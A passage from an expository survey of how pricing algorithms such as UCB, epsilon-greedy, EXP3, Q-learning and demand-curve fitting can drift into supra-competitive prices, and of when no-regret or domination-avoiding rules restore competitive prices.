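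With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the average is then 0.74 at the high price and 0.57 at the low price. Both sellers have learned to collude by the paper's definition, even though they never stop experimenting. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3, the averages are 0.50 and 0.66, so the low price does better. Even with γ close to 0, β must be above about 0.63 for the high price to do better under this rule. The rule is artificial, but it shows that independent random draws can still produce correlated prices if both sellers vary their behaviour on the same schedule.

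### Falling into step

Sellers can also become correlated through learning itself. The proof for fixed ε takes each combination of rankings separately and shows where the averages would go if that combination lasted, so it does not cover sellers whose rankings keep changing together. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) reports this pattern in Q-learning, a related method.

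Their learners also explore at a fixed rate, but they do not give all past payoffs equal weight. Each new payoff moves the estimate by a fixed fraction of the difference, which was 5 per cent in their simulations. Older payoffs therefore fade from the estimate. (Q-learning usually also adds an estimate of future rewards, but the same pattern appears without it.)

In pricing terms, the cycle works as follows.

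1. Both sellers price high. Now and then one prices low as an experiment, earns a large profit, and raises its estimate for the low price.
2. Eventually one seller ranks the low price first and switches. Its rival now earns very little at the high price and soon switches as well.
3. With both pricing low, the estimate for the low price falls quickly. The sellers rarely try the high price, so their estimates for it remain close to what it earned when both charged it.
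4. The high price ranks first again, and both return to it.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. Both sellers change back at nearly the same time, so neither ever learns how bad it is to price high while the rival prices low. The sellers do not punish each other, and their learners do not remember individual past rounds.

In one of the paper's games, two players each decide whether to put $2 into a shared pool, which grows by 80 per cent before they split it equally. Rescaled, this is the Prisoner's Dilemma with β = 0.9 and γ = 0.1. With ε = 0.1 and identical starting estimates, the paper's formula implies that players in the cycle rank cooperation first about 99 per cent of the time. In this idealised version, the cycle is impossible only when ε is above two thirds, which is much more exploration than is usual.

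These players have not learned to collude under the definition used by Douglas and colleagues, because their rankings keep changing. They still cooperate in most rounds, so a proof that two sellers never settle on the high price does not show that they usually charge the low one.

The cycle disappears if the learners update their estimates for both options at the same speed. They can do this if they can work out after each round what the other option would have earned. In an example from Banchio and Mantegazza, two firms with no costs each choose a price of $2 or $0.50. The cheaper firm serves the whole market, firms with equal prices split it, and total demand is 3 minus the lower price. Each firm earns $1 if both charge $2, and $0.625 if both charge $0.50. A firm that charges $0.50 while the other charges $2 earns $1.25.

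Suppose both firms charge $2 and neither experiments. A firm that updates only its profit estimate for the price it charges can keep earning $1 indefinitely. A firm that also calculates the profit from undercutting will find that it would earn $1.25, and will cut its price. Once both charge $0.50, the same calculation shows that returning to $2 alone would earn nothing, so both stay at the low price. But a firm can make this calculation only if it has a model of demand and knows its rival's price, and naive sellers have neither.

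### Sellers that explore first and then commit

If sellers stop experimenting, early chance events can permanently affect their prices. Suppose two explore-then-commit sellers choose prices at random while exploring. Their prices then match about half the time, so the left side of the synchronicity condition is close to (1 + β − γ)/2, which is 0.65 for β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3. Both sellers commit to the high price only if enough matches occur by chance to raise the left side above 1.

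The probability that both sellers settle on the high price is easy to calculate when exploration is very short. If both price high in a single round of exploration, each has an average of 0.6 for the high price and a default value of 0 for the untried low price, so both commit to the high price. No other outcome leads to this, and it has a probability of exactly 1/4, or 0.25. After two rounds, the probability is 3/16, or about 0.19, because the sellers must have either both priced high twice or matched once on each price.

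For longer exploration, Douglas and colleagues approximate the probability as e^(−Ct), where t is the number of exploration rounds and

C = (1 − β + γ)² / (2[β² + (1 − γ)²] + (1 + β − γ)²).

With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3, C is about 0.145, so every ten rounds reduce the probability by a factor of about four. With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, C is only 0.006, and the same reduction takes about 230 rounds. Collusion lasts longer when matching on the high price earns nearly as much as undercutting.

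The formula describes how fast the probability falls, but it doesn't give the probability accurately when exploration is short. For one round with β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3, it gives 0.87, while the actual probability is 0.25. It also treats the averages as normally distributed. The paper's rigorous bound confirms that the probability falls exponentially, but the rate in that bound is much slower, with an exponent of about 0.0023 per round for the same payoffs.

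Longer exploration therefore protects buyers from this kind of collusion. But if two sellers happen to match prices too often while exploring, they will charge the high price forever.

### How early competition can lead to later collusion

Epsilon-greedy sellers with a decaying ε also stop experimenting, but gradually. Douglas and colleagues analyse a version in which ε is η^t in round t, where η is slightly less than 1.

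In an example with η = 0.999, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, both sellers start by choosing almost entirely at random. The high price earns about 0.3 on average and the low price about 0.55, so both rank the low price first. As ε shrinks, they charge it more often. When both charge the low price, neither can undercut the other, so its average earnings fall towards 0.1.

By then they have almost stopped trying the high price, so its average barely changes. Each seller tries it about 500 times, and its rival matches about 125 of those attempts. The high price's average stays near 0.6 × 125/500 = 0.15, so on these expected figures the low price's average falls below it after about 7,250 rounds. Both sellers have priced low in roughly 6,400 of those rounds.

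If only one seller then returns to the high price, it earns 0 and its average for that price falls again. But once both return in the same round, each earns 0.6 and the high price becomes more attractive. With almost no exploration left, both keep charging it. The sellers abandon the low price because thousands of rounds of competition have made it look bad.

The general rule follows from the same calculation. While both sellers rank the low price first, each tries the high price in round t with probability η^t/2, and both try it with probability η^(2t)/4. Adding these up over all rounds gives the expected number of attempts and matches:

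attempts = 1 / [2(1 − η)]

matches = 1 / [4(1 − η²)]

Dividing the second by the first gives a synchronicity on the high price of

1 / [2(1 + η)],

which approaches 1/4 as η approaches 1. It is lower than the one half expected from two sellers tossing coins because the later attempts usually meet a rival that is pricing low. The average at the high price is then about β/4, while the average at the low price tends towards γ. Collusion is therefore likely when β/4 is greater than γ, or

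γ/β < 1/4.

The paper's simulations show a boundary close to this line. The boundary is less sharp when ε decays faster, because the sellers then try the high price fewer times and luck matters more. At γ/β = 0.2, the paper's approximation gives a collusion probability of about 80 per cent for η = 0.99 and above 99 per cent for η = 0.999, which means about ten times as much random experimentation. More exploration thus makes collusion more likely here, the opposite of its effect on explore-then-commit sellers.

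The ratio γ/β is below 1/4 only if a seller that prices high while its rival prices low would gain less than a quarter as much profit if both priced low as if both priced high. In the earlier two-seller market, where β is 8/11 and γ is 5/11, the ratio is 0.625. Without noise, the rule of thumb predicts that sellers with a slowly decaying ε will compete in that market, while two identical UCB sellers will rank the high price first.

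The threshold of 1/4 applies only to this kind of decay, in which the expected total number of experiments is finite. Under the slower schedule described earlier, where ε shrinks roughly as t^(−1/3), sellers keep trying the high price forever. While both rank the low price first, their later attempts rarely coincide, so synchronicity on the high price keeps falling towards zero and the high price's average payoff falls with it. The high price then cannot overtake the low one in the same way.

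Q-learners that gradually stop experimenting can also end up cooperating or competing. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, derives the exact relationship between the learning rate and the payoffs that determines which outcome occurs.

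## Does it survive noisy demand, separate experiments and different software?

Two identical UCB sellers keep charging the same price because they have identical records. In a real market, sales vary from day to day, so sellers charging the same price would soon have different records. They may also start at different times, choose different settings or buy different programs.

### Noisy demand

Hansen, Misra and Pai tested the effect of noise in *Algorithmic Collusion*. Their two sellers have no costs, and a seller that charges p while its rival charges q sells

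0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6q

units. The Nash price is 0.40 and the jointly optimal price is 0.80. Each seller chooses among 91 prices, from $0.10 to $1.00 in steps of one cent, and learns only from its own profit.

Both use a version of UCB called UCB-tuned, which gives a smaller bonus to a price whose profits have varied little. In period t, a price that the seller has charged n times has the value

average profit + √((ln t / n) · min(1/4, V)),

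where V is the variance of past profits at that price plus √(2 ln t / n). The sellers also stop considering a price once it is clearly worse than another.

The noise is a random amount between −1/δ and 1/δ added to each period's profit, where δ is the signal-to-noise ratio. Without noise, a seller earns 0.144 when both charge the Nash price and 0.192 when both charge the jointly optimal price. Noise can change profit by up to 0.1 when δ is 10 and by up to 10 when δ is 0.1.

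The table gives results from the last 1,000 of 2 million periods, across 500 runs. The last column is for a single company that sets both prices.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price, two UCB sellers | Runs in which their prices differed by less than a cent | Median price, single company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.47 | 3% | 0.66 |
| **0.2** | 0.45 | 4% | 0.73 |
| **0.4** | 0.48 | 7% | 0.76 |
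| **1** | 0.64 | 25% | 0.78 |
| **2.5** | 0.70 | 54% | 0.80 |
| **5** | 0.74 | 64% | 0.80 |
| **10** | 0.75 | 69% | 0.80 |

Prices stay high even with a good deal of noise. With a ratio of 1, the median price is still 60 per cent above the Nash price when the noise is five times as large as the profit from perfect collusion. Prices come close to the competitive level only when the noise is larger still, and by then even the single company has trouble finding its best price.

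Hansen and colleagues explain the pattern using a market with only two prices. When there is little noise, the two sellers' estimates of what each price earns stay close to each other, so UCB makes them try the same prices at about the same time. Heavy noise makes their early experiments nearly independent, and both find that the low price earns more. They could still discover that pricing high together earns more, but their estimates for the high price differ, so they rarely return to it in the same period. Returning alone earns little. The paper proves convergence to the high price only for demand without noise, and does not determine how much noise prevents it.

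The choice of program matters as much as the noise. When both sellers used epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.01, the median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. When one seller used UCB and the other copied its price in the same period, the median price ranged from 0.65 with the most noise to 0.80 with the least, almost the same as for the single company. Two sellers with different software can therefore collude more reliably than two with the same software, if one copies the other's price.

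The 2020 version of *Algorithmic Collusion* reports further checks with standard UCB, longer runs, a different index rule and a different demand formula. Median prices were between 0.66 and 0.79 with the least noise, and between 0.45 and 0.53 with the most.

Hansen and colleagues also looked for this pattern in the prices of 830 best-selling products on Amazon, which other researchers had recorded in 2014 and 2015. For each product, they compared the two most prominent sellers. They used the variation in the number of new reviews per day to approximate demand noise. In the quarter of products with the least variation, the two sellers' prices were more correlated, and higher relative to other sellers' prices, than in the rest. This fits the simulations, but the data do not include the sellers' pricing rules or costs. A cost change affecting both sellers would also make their prices move together.

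### Different settings and starting times

Douglas and colleagues returned to the noiseless Prisoner's Dilemma and gave the two UCB sellers different exploration bonuses. They ran 73,000 games of 10,000 rounds each, with randomly drawn payoffs and bonuses. In 41.3 per cent of games, both sellers ended up ranking the high price first. Sellers with identical settings and the same tie-breaking rule would have done so in every game.

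Once the payoffs and settings are fixed, nothing in these games is random, so the result is always the same. But a slight change in the settings can switch the result from collusion to competition, and Douglas and colleagues found no simple rule for predicting which will occur.

In a second set of 71,000 games, one seller started up to 99 rounds before the other. While alone, it earned 2β from the high price and 2γ from the low one, as if it served both sellers' customers. Collusion was the outcome in 37.7 per cent of these games. The length of the head start made little difference, with collusion in 38.6 per cent of games where it was under 20 rounds and 36.0 per cent where it was 80 or more.

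These percentages depend on how the researchers drew the payoffs, so they do not predict how often collusion would occur in a real market. They show that UCB sellers can learn to rank the high price first even if they are not perfectly synchronized from the start.

Douglas and colleagues then added noise in a market with 100 prices between 0 and 10. Each unit costs a seller 1, and a seller that charges p against a rival's q has a market share of

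e^(−p) / (e^(−p) + e^(−q)),

a version of the logit formula that economists often use for consumer choice. The Nash price is 3. Because every customer buys from one of the two sellers however high the prices are, the joint optimum is the highest price on the list.

Without noise, UCB sellers learned to charge that highest price. When market shares varied randomly, they generally charged less than that, and less than explore-then-commit sellers did. Epsilon-greedy sellers tended to stay near the Nash price. UCB is therefore the most collusive of these rules only without noise.

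### Leaving the rival out of a demand curve

Many firms fit a demand curve to their past prices and sales, instead of keeping an average for each price, and charge the price that would earn the most on that curve. If the curve leaves out the rival's price, the result depends on how the two prices moved together in the past.

An appendix to the 2020 version of *Algorithmic Collusion* explains this with two extreme cases. Both are easy to work out for the two-seller market described earlier, in which a seller sells 2.5 − p + 0.4q units when it charges p and its rival charges q.

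If the two prices have varied independently, the seller lost 1 unit of sales on average when it raised its price by 1, so it estimates the effect of its own price correctly. The rival's average price affects only the seller's estimate of the overall level of demand. The seller therefore charges the best response to that average price, and two such sellers end up at the Nash price of 1.5625.

Now suppose the two prices have always been equal. Whenever the seller raised its price by 1, it lost 1 unit but gained back 0.4 because its rival's price rose too. It therefore sees a loss of only 0.6 units and fits the curve 2.5 − 0.6p. The best price on that curve is 2.5/1.2, or 2.083, which is the joint optimum. This error is called *omitted-variable bias*, because the seller attributes to its own price an effect that partly comes from its rival's.

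Most histories lie between these extremes. Let r be the average change in the rival's price when the seller's own price rises by 1, calculated as the covariance of the two prices divided by the variance of the seller's own. The seller then estimates that it loses 1 − 0.4r units for each such increase. If both sellers have the same r, they stop changing their prices when both charge

2.5 / (1.6 − 0.4r).

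For example, this price is 1.79 when r = 0.5, but it falls to 1.39, below the Nash price, when r = −0.5. The ratio r matters for the same reason that synchronicity matters to sellers with only two prices.

### Experiments that stop

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, show that r can become positive even when sellers experiment independently. Their firms begin by charging random prices, which could represent manual pricing before they installed the software. They then stop experimenting, and in every later period each firm fits a demand curve to its own data and charges the price that looks best.

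Suppose two sellers in the market above have charged independent random prices, with an average of 1.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, for 100 periods. For simplicity, assume r is exactly 0 after those periods and demand has no noise.

| Period after the experiments | r in past data | Price both charge |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 1.49 |
| **2** | 0.25 | 1.59 |
| **3** | 0.48 | 1.70 |
| **4** | 0.66 | 1.81 |

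In the first period, both sellers correctly conclude that 1.20 is too low and charge the best response to it, 1.49. This joint increase is large compared with the earlier random variation, so it alone raises r from 0 to 0.25. Customers now seem to the sellers less sensitive to price than they are, so both charge 1.59, which is above the Nash price. This second joint increase raises r again.

The main step in Baek and colleagues' proof shows that the correlation does not fade. As long as both sellers charge more than their own past averages, each new period adds to it. Suppose one seller's price falls back to its past average while the other's is still above its own. Charging exactly the average leaves the first seller's estimate of price sensitivity unchanged. But the rival's high price increases the first seller's sales, so its fitted demand curve moves up and its price rises again. Neither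 seller can therefore be the first to drop below its average. The same argument works in reverse for two sellers that start too high and cut their prices together.

Baek and colleagues derive the final price for sellers that experiment around the same average, in the limit of very small experiments and a very long later phase. In the market above, sellers that start below the Nash price of 1.5625 or above the joint optimum of 2.083 end up at the joint optimum. Sellers that start between these two prices end up where they began. If they start at 1.80, both first cut their prices towards the best response of 1.61, but cutting together makes r positive, which pushes their prices back up to 1.80, where r is 0.53.

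Prices can end up above the Nash level even if the sellers start at different prices. This happens whenever each seller's starting average price is above its best response to the other's, or each is below it. If both averages are drawn at random from a range that includes the Nash price, this happens at least 40 per cent of the time in the market above. With the same draws, it happens at least 25 per cent of the time for any strength of competition.

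Moderate demand noise does not prevent the effect, but it can make the outcome depend on chance. In one simulation, two sellers experimented around a price of 0.66, just below the Nash price of 0.667. The noise had a standard deviation of about 7 per cent of Nash sales. Roughly a quarter of the 2,500 runs stayed near the Nash price, and the rest moved close to the joint optimum of 1.00. Larger price experiments bring prices closer to the Nash level, because they give each seller more data in which its price moved independently of the other's.

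Baek and colleagues also simulated the Boston rental market, treating 801 representative rentals as separate firms facing 920 representative households. They set the model's costs so that actual rents were the Nash prices. Rents at the joint optimum were typically about 25 per cent higher. After 50 periods of experiments and 450 of fitting demand curves, rents were above the Nash level for a wide range of starting prices.

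The effect was weakest when landlords experimented around actual rents, and strongest when they all started well above or well below them. Landlords who adopt pricing software would probably start near their current rents, so the largest effects may not be the most realistic. But the increases appeared quickly. In simulations that started 20 per cent above or below actual rents, the median rent was above the Nash level after only five periods of fitting demand curves.

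### Experiments that continue

The sellers studied by Wu and Zeevi never completely stop experimenting. In each period, an oblivious seller fits a demand curve to its own prices and sales, calculates the best price, and adds a small random amount to it. The variance of this amount can shrink over time or stay constant.

Wu and Zeevi show that the estimated slope of such a seller's demand curve has two sources of error. In the market above, it is

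−1 + 0.4r + w.

The term w comes from demand noise. If a seller happens to try high prices on busy days, w is positive, and customers again seem less sensitive to price than they are. This error goes to zero if the seller's total price variation, the sum of squared deviations from its average price, grows faster than log n · log log n over n periods. Price experiments can shrink fairly quickly and still meet this condition, so a seller can average out the noise in its own demand. But the bias from r can remain no matter how much data the seller collects.

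When total price variation grows somewhat more slowly than n, each seller's average price converges, but Wu and Zeevi's proof does not determine the limit. For two sellers, prices stay constant if they satisfy two equations with four unknowns (the two prices and the two values of r), so many combinations are possible. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt derived the same equations in 2015 for sellers that do not experiment and face no noise, so adding experiments and noise does not remove the ambiguity.

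Wu and Zeevi call these combinations *pseudo-equilibria*. In one figure, three runs used the same market and the same experiments, which shrank at a rate that works well for a monopolist. One run ended near the Nash price, one near the joint optimum, and one near neither. In a larger set of simulations where both sellers' experiments shrank at the same rate, most runs ended above the Nash price.

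The high prices disappeared when the two sellers reduced their experimentation at different rates. In these simulations, the variance of one seller's experiments shrank in proportion to n^(−0.2) and the other's in proportion to n^(−0.9). Long-run prices clustered around the Nash price, but the prices of the seller that experimented less still varied noticeably between runs.

This happens because each seller's r is divided by its own price variation. If one seller's variation is 100 times its rival's, its r must be between −0.1 and 0.1, while the rival's can be between −10 and 10. If the gap keeps growing, the r of the seller that experiments more goes to zero. That seller learns how its own price affects its sales and charges the best response to its rival's average price. Its regret, relative to playing the best response in every period, grows more slowly than T. The other seller usually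 keeps a biased estimate, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

Wu and Zeevi argue that this leads each seller to keep increasing its experiments to stay ahead of the other. Because prices are bounded, total variation can grow at most in proportion to n, which a seller achieves by experimenting at a constant rate forever. They base this step on the sellers' incentives and do not prove it as a theorem.

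If both sellers experiment at a constant rate, the correlation fades and their prices return to the Nash level, apart from the random amounts the sellers keep adding. The proof requires the experiments to be large relative to the effect of the omitted prices. In one set of simulations, prices still converged even though all 18 markets failed this condition by a factor of 10 or more. The result resembles the earlier one for epsilon-greedy sellers with a fixed ε, and Wu and Zeevi found the same pattern when their sellers used epsilon-greedy exploration.

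Constantly experimenting with prices is expensive. In the market above, random price changes with a variance of 0.1 cost a seller 0.1 in revenue per period. Moving from the Nash price to the joint optimum would raise its revenue by only 0.16.

### Choosing whether to watch the rival

An informed seller, which includes its rival's price in its demand curve, can avoid this cost because its estimates are correct in the long run even if its experiments shrink. Wu and Zeevi prove that if all sellers are informed and their experiments shrink at a rate that meets mild conditions, prices converge to the Nash level and the per-period cost of experimenting falls to zero.

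They then treat the choice of model as a game. Suppose the rival's price affects demand more than before, so that a seller sells 2.5 − p + 0.6q units. Oblivious sellers experiment at a constant rate with a variance of 0.1, and informed sellers gradually shrink their experiments. The theorems imply the following long-run revenue per period.

| | Rival is oblivious | Rival is informed |
|---|---|---|
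| **Seller is oblivious** | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| **Seller is informed** | 3.19 | 3.19 |

Being informed is better whatever the rival does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both sellers to be informed. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is also the best outcome in the table for both. A simulation of one seller of each kind gave the same figures, 3.09 and 3.19.

An informed seller could earn even more if it could predict its rival's next price exactly, including the random part. In a simulation of this case, the informed seller earned 3.41 and the oblivious one 3.14. Wu and Zeevi treat this result as an upper limit on the value of better forecasts.

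The table leaves out the case in which collusion is most likely. If two oblivious sellers let their experiments shrink at the same rate, their prices usually settle above the Nash level, and both can earn more than 3.19. Wu and Zeevi exclude this case because they expect the race to push both sellers into constant experiments. But that argument depends on measuring success by regret. A seller that experiments more than its rival reduces its regret, but it may also reduce its revenue if this brings both prices down to the Nash level. Sellers that care about revenue might therefore prefer to keep letting their experiments shrink at the same rate.

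### Why the results differ

The table compares the long-run prices in these studies.

| Study | What each seller learns from | Experiments | Long-run prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and colleagues | Average profit at each price | Chosen by UCB | High with little noise, near Nash with a lot |
| Baek and colleagues | Demand curve without the rival's price | Independent, then none | Above Nash if starting prices are similar |
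| Wu and Zeevi | Demand curve without the rival's price | Shrinking at the same rate | Different in each run, mostly above Nash |
| Wu and Zeevi | Demand curve without the rival's price | Shrinking at very different rates | Clustered near Nash |
| Wu and Zeevi | Demand curve without the rival's price | Constant | Nash |
| Wu and Zeevi | Demand curve with the rival's price | Shrinking | Nash |

The results for oblivious sellers are compatible, although the papers' conclusions sound opposed. Baek and colleagues find high prices when independent experiments end, and Wu and Zeevi find competitive prices when those experiments continue without tapering off. In both cases, the outcome depends on how much of a seller's data comes from independent price changes rather than changes both sellers made together. The papers disagree mainly about which situation to expect. Baek and colleagues take the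 firms' software as given, while Wu and Zeevi assume that firms will switch to another rule when it performs better.

UCB sellers move together because their records are similar, so demand noise that makes the records different can separate them. Sellers that fit demand curves instead move together because they start from similar prices and make the same correction. Noise that is independent between these sellers largely averages out of their estimates, so their prices stay correlated.

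Differences between sellers also protect buyers less than Wu and Zeevi's result might suggest. Their result requires one seller's price variation to outgrow the other's without limit. In Baek and colleagues' model, one firm's initial experiments can be much larger than another's, and prices still end up above the Nash level if the starting averages are suitable. However, all the firms in that model use the same kind of demand curve and switch to it at the same time.

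None of these studies covers the full range of software that competing sellers might use, and outcomes vary widely among the mixed cases they cover. Prices reach the Nash level when an informed seller faces an oblivious one that keeps experimenting. Two UCB sellers with different settings collude in about 40% of games, and a UCB seller whose rival copies its price ends up close to the joint optimum.

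## Does a no-regret guarantee keep prices competitive?

In the long run, a no-regret rule earns at least as much per round as the best fixed price would have earned against the rivals' actual prices. When there are only two prices, this guarantee rules out collusion, because a seller at the collusive price could have earned more by undercutting. With more prices, whether it rules out collusion depends on how customers respond, and it can fail to do so if only one of the sellers uses such a rule.

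### Believed and true regret

UCB's regret guarantee does not cover payoffs that depend on what a rival charges. The two identical UCB sellers from the earlier example, with β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3, both charge the low price in 12 of a million rounds and both charge the high price in the rest. The table compares the regret a seller would calculate from its own records with its true external regret.

| | From the seller's own records | Against the rival's actual prices |
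|---|---|---|
| **What the low price would earn while the rival prices high** | 0.3 | 1 |
| **Regret per round at the high price** | None | 0.4 |
| **Total regret after a million rounds** | 3.6 | About 400,000 |

In general, each seller's true regret is 1 − β in every round at the high price, but its own records show none.

EXP3 avoids this error by choosing at random. The rival cannot know the current draw, so the rounds in which an EXP3 seller tries the low price are a fair sample of what the rival is doing at the time. EXP3's guarantee therefore holds even when payoffs react to the seller's past choices, but the sellers must draw their random numbers independently. If two identical EXP3 sellers used the same random seed, they would match prices in every round, and the high price would look better to both, as it does with UCB.

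### The proof for two prices

Suppose a seller in the Prisoner's Dilemma has priced high in N rounds. In each of those rounds it would have earned more by pricing low. If its rival priced high, it gave up 1 − β, and if its rival priced low, it gave up γ. Always pricing low would have changed nothing in the other rounds, so

external regret ≥ N × (the smaller of 1 − β and γ).

If external regret per round goes to zero, the share of rounds in which the seller prices high must also go to zero.

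The bound can be quite tight. Exponential weights is similar to EXP3, but is for learners that can work out what every option would have earned. Hartline proves that with K options and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected regret after T rounds is at most 2√(T ln K) if the learning rate is tuned to T. For two prices and a million rounds, that is 1,665. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3, each high-price round adds at least 0.3 to the seller's regret, so the seller prices high in at most 5,550 rounds on average, or 0.6 per cent of the total.

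This argument makes no assumption about the rival, so a no-regret seller would price low even against a rival that always priced high. Sellers can also compete without a no-regret guarantee. Epsilon-greedy sellers with a fixed ε do so, although their constant experimenting keeps their regret per round from falling to zero.

### When there are more than two prices

The proof works because the low price is better whatever the rival does. With more prices to choose from, the best choice depends on what the rival charges.

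In some markets, vanishing regret is still enough. Take the earlier market in which a seller sells 2.5 − p + 0.4q units, and let x and y be the amounts by which the two sellers' prices exceed the Nash price of 1.5625. If the first seller had charged the Nash price instead, it would have earned x² − 0.4xy more. The second would have earned y² − 0.4xy more. These two amounts add up to

x² + y² − 0.8xy ≥ 0.6(x² + y²).

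If both sellers' external regret vanishes, the average of the left side cannot stay above zero. Their prices must therefore be close to the Nash price in nearly every round.

Other kinds of demand allow more. The general description of what no-regret learners can do together is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution over combinations of prices under which no seller could raise its average payoff by committing to one fixed price:

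(expected payoff under the distribution) ≥ (expected payoff of any fixed price, with the others' prices drawn as before).

If every seller's external regret vanishes, the frequencies of the price combinations approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Conversely, for every such equilibrium there are no-regret rules that lead to it.

Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, computed the coarse correlated equilibria farthest from the Nash equilibrium. With linear demand, these equilibria contained only prices near the Nash price. With all-or-nothing demand, where the cheapest seller gets every customer, they included prices no rational seller would charge.

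Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove a stronger result for logit demand. Their market is the one in which Douglas and colleagues tested noisy demand, but without noise or costs, so the Nash price is 2 instead of 3. Every customer buys from one of the two sellers. For any price above 2, Nisan and Zerah construct a coarse correlated equilibrium in which both sellers always charge at least that price.

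In this construction, the sellers switch together between the target price and a much higher one. For a target of 3, both could charge 3 in seven rounds out of every eight and 21 in the eighth. The table shows what a seller would earn against a rival that follows this cycle.

| Seller's prices | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| **Follow the cycle** | 2.63 |
| **Always 2.8** | 1.70 |
| **Always 18.2** | 2.14 |
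| **2.56 when the rival charges 3, and 18.2 when it charges 21** | 3.51 |

If both charged the Nash price, each would earn 1. The best fixed price is 18.2, but it sells almost nothing in seven rounds out of eight. A low fixed price sells in every round but gives up most of the profit in the eighth. A seller that follows the cycle therefore has no external regret, although it could earn much more by undercutting its rival at both prices.

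The theorem shows what the guarantee permits, but ordinary no-regret rules may behave differently. Sellers could keep to such a cycle with a rule that follows it for as long as the rival does and switches to EXP3 otherwise, but nobody would arrive at that rule by accident. Nisan and Zerah also simulated two standard rules: multiplicative weights, which is much like exponential weights, and follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random amounts to each price's past earnings and picks the price with the highest total. In a logit market where customers can decide not to buy, both converged to the Nash price over a million rounds with 15 prices.

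### Dropping prices that always do worse

In the cycle above, a price of 20.9 earns more than 21 whether the rival charges 3 or 21. External regret does not capture this because it compares the whole cycle with charging 20.9 in every round, which would earn only 1.37.

Nisan and Zerah therefore consider *domination-avoiding* sellers, which rarely use prices with a consistently bad record. One price δ-dominates another if it would have earned more in at least a share 1 − δ of past rounds. A seller is domination-avoiding if, for any ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that it uses δ-dominated prices in at most a share ε of rounds in the long run.

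When both sellers learn this way, they drop high prices one after another. Suppose the list runs from 0 to 21 in steps of 0.1. Charging 20.9 earns more than charging 21 whatever listed price the other seller charges, so both sellers eventually stop charging 21. Once they do, 20.8 earns more than 20.9 in nearly every round, so they drop 20.9 as well. They drop very low prices in the same way, starting with the lowest. The process stops when only 2.0 and 2.1 are left. Nisan and Zerah prove that any two such sellers with identical costs and logit demand almost always end up within two steps of the Nash price, including when customers can choose not to buy.

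Two UCB sellers that keep charging the high price in the Prisoner's Dilemma are not domination-avoiding, because the definition depends on what each price would have earned against the rival's actual choices, not on the earnings the seller recorded.

The theorem can still apply to a seller that remembers past prices. Such a seller could run a separate copy of a domination-avoiding rule for each combination of last round's prices, and the combined rule would still be domination-avoiding. But a Q-learner that values future profits may learn that a price cut today leads to low profits later, and so keep a price that earns less in the current round. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, which Nisan and Zerah take as their starting point, such learners usually earned profits about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Nisan and Zerah regard this foresight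 as the main limitation of their result. The theorem also requires every seller to use a domination-avoiding rule, and it does not establish how long the process takes.

### Mean-based rules

Many common rules meet a stricter condition. A rule is *mean-based* if it rarely chooses an option whose average past payoff is clearly below another's. Formally, there is a sequence γ_t that shrinks to zero, and whenever option a trails some other option by more than γ_t on average, the rule chooses a with probability at most γ_t. (This γ_t has nothing to do with the payoff γ.)

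The term "mean-based" is misleading because it refers to the average of what each option would have earned in every round, including rounds in which the learner chose another option. Suitable versions of EXP3, multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader are mean-based. UCB is not, even though it ranks prices by the average earnings it recorded when it chose them.

Bichler and colleagues prove that if all players use mean-based rules in a game with finitely many options, they end up choosing only options that survive repeated removal of dominated ones. An option is dominated if another option, or a random mixture of others, always does better. The players need to see only their own payoffs and may join at different times. Payoffs can be noisy if the noise is bounded, independent from round to round and zero on average. For identical sellers with all-or-nothing, linear or logit demand,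 the surviving prices are at or next to the Nash price. The result covers both the prices sellers currently charge and how often they charge each price in the long run.

Many bandit rules are not mean-based, so Bichler and colleagues also ran experiments. They paired four programs in five markets, two of which had sellers with different costs. Each seller chose from 21 prices, and each pairing ran ten times in each market for 250,000 rounds. The programs were epsilon-greedy, UCB-tuned, a version of EXP3 with a fixed exploration rate, and Thompson sampling, which chooses arms using random draws from its current beliefs about them.

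Among these programs, only the pairing of two UCB sellers consistently reached high prices, though the outcome varied a lot from run to run. UCB paired with epsilon-greedy ended slightly above the Nash price, and every other pairing ended close to it. High prices were much less common with more than three UCB sellers. High prices also persisted with Q-learning, which the researchers tested separately for comparison.

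Having sellers use different software therefore protected buyers well in these experiments. The experiments did not include sellers that fit demand curves or a seller that copies its rival's price, a strategy that led to high prices in the simulations by Hansen and colleagues. They also used a version of EXP3 that is not mean-based, because the researchers thought the versions with a proof explore for too long to be practical.

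Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-Based Algorithms*, show why this is hard to avoid for learners that see only their own payoffs. A seller has to keep trying a poor price to be sure it is still poor, but the definition limits how often the seller can do so. They prove that γ_t can shrink no faster than in proportion to 1/√t, so after a million rounds it is still at least about 0.001, up to a constant factor. They also designed two new mean-based rules that converged faster than earlier ones in simulations, and showed that a rule can be both mean-based and no-regret.

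### One learner and one optimiser

All these results assume that every seller uses a suitable rule. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where only one does.

Two sellers have no costs, and their customers will pay up to 1. The cheaper seller gets all the customers, and the sellers split them if their prices are equal. If prices come in steps of 0.01, competitive prices are at most 0.02. One seller, the learner, can use any no-regret rule. The other, the optimiser, looks for prices that earn it a high profit against the learner.

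The optimiser can do this without reacting to the learner. Suppose it draws a price uniformly at random in every round. A learner that charges p then sells with probability about 1 − p and earns about p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.50. The no-regret rule therefore leads the learner to 0.50, and the optimiser makes a sale whenever it draws a lower price.

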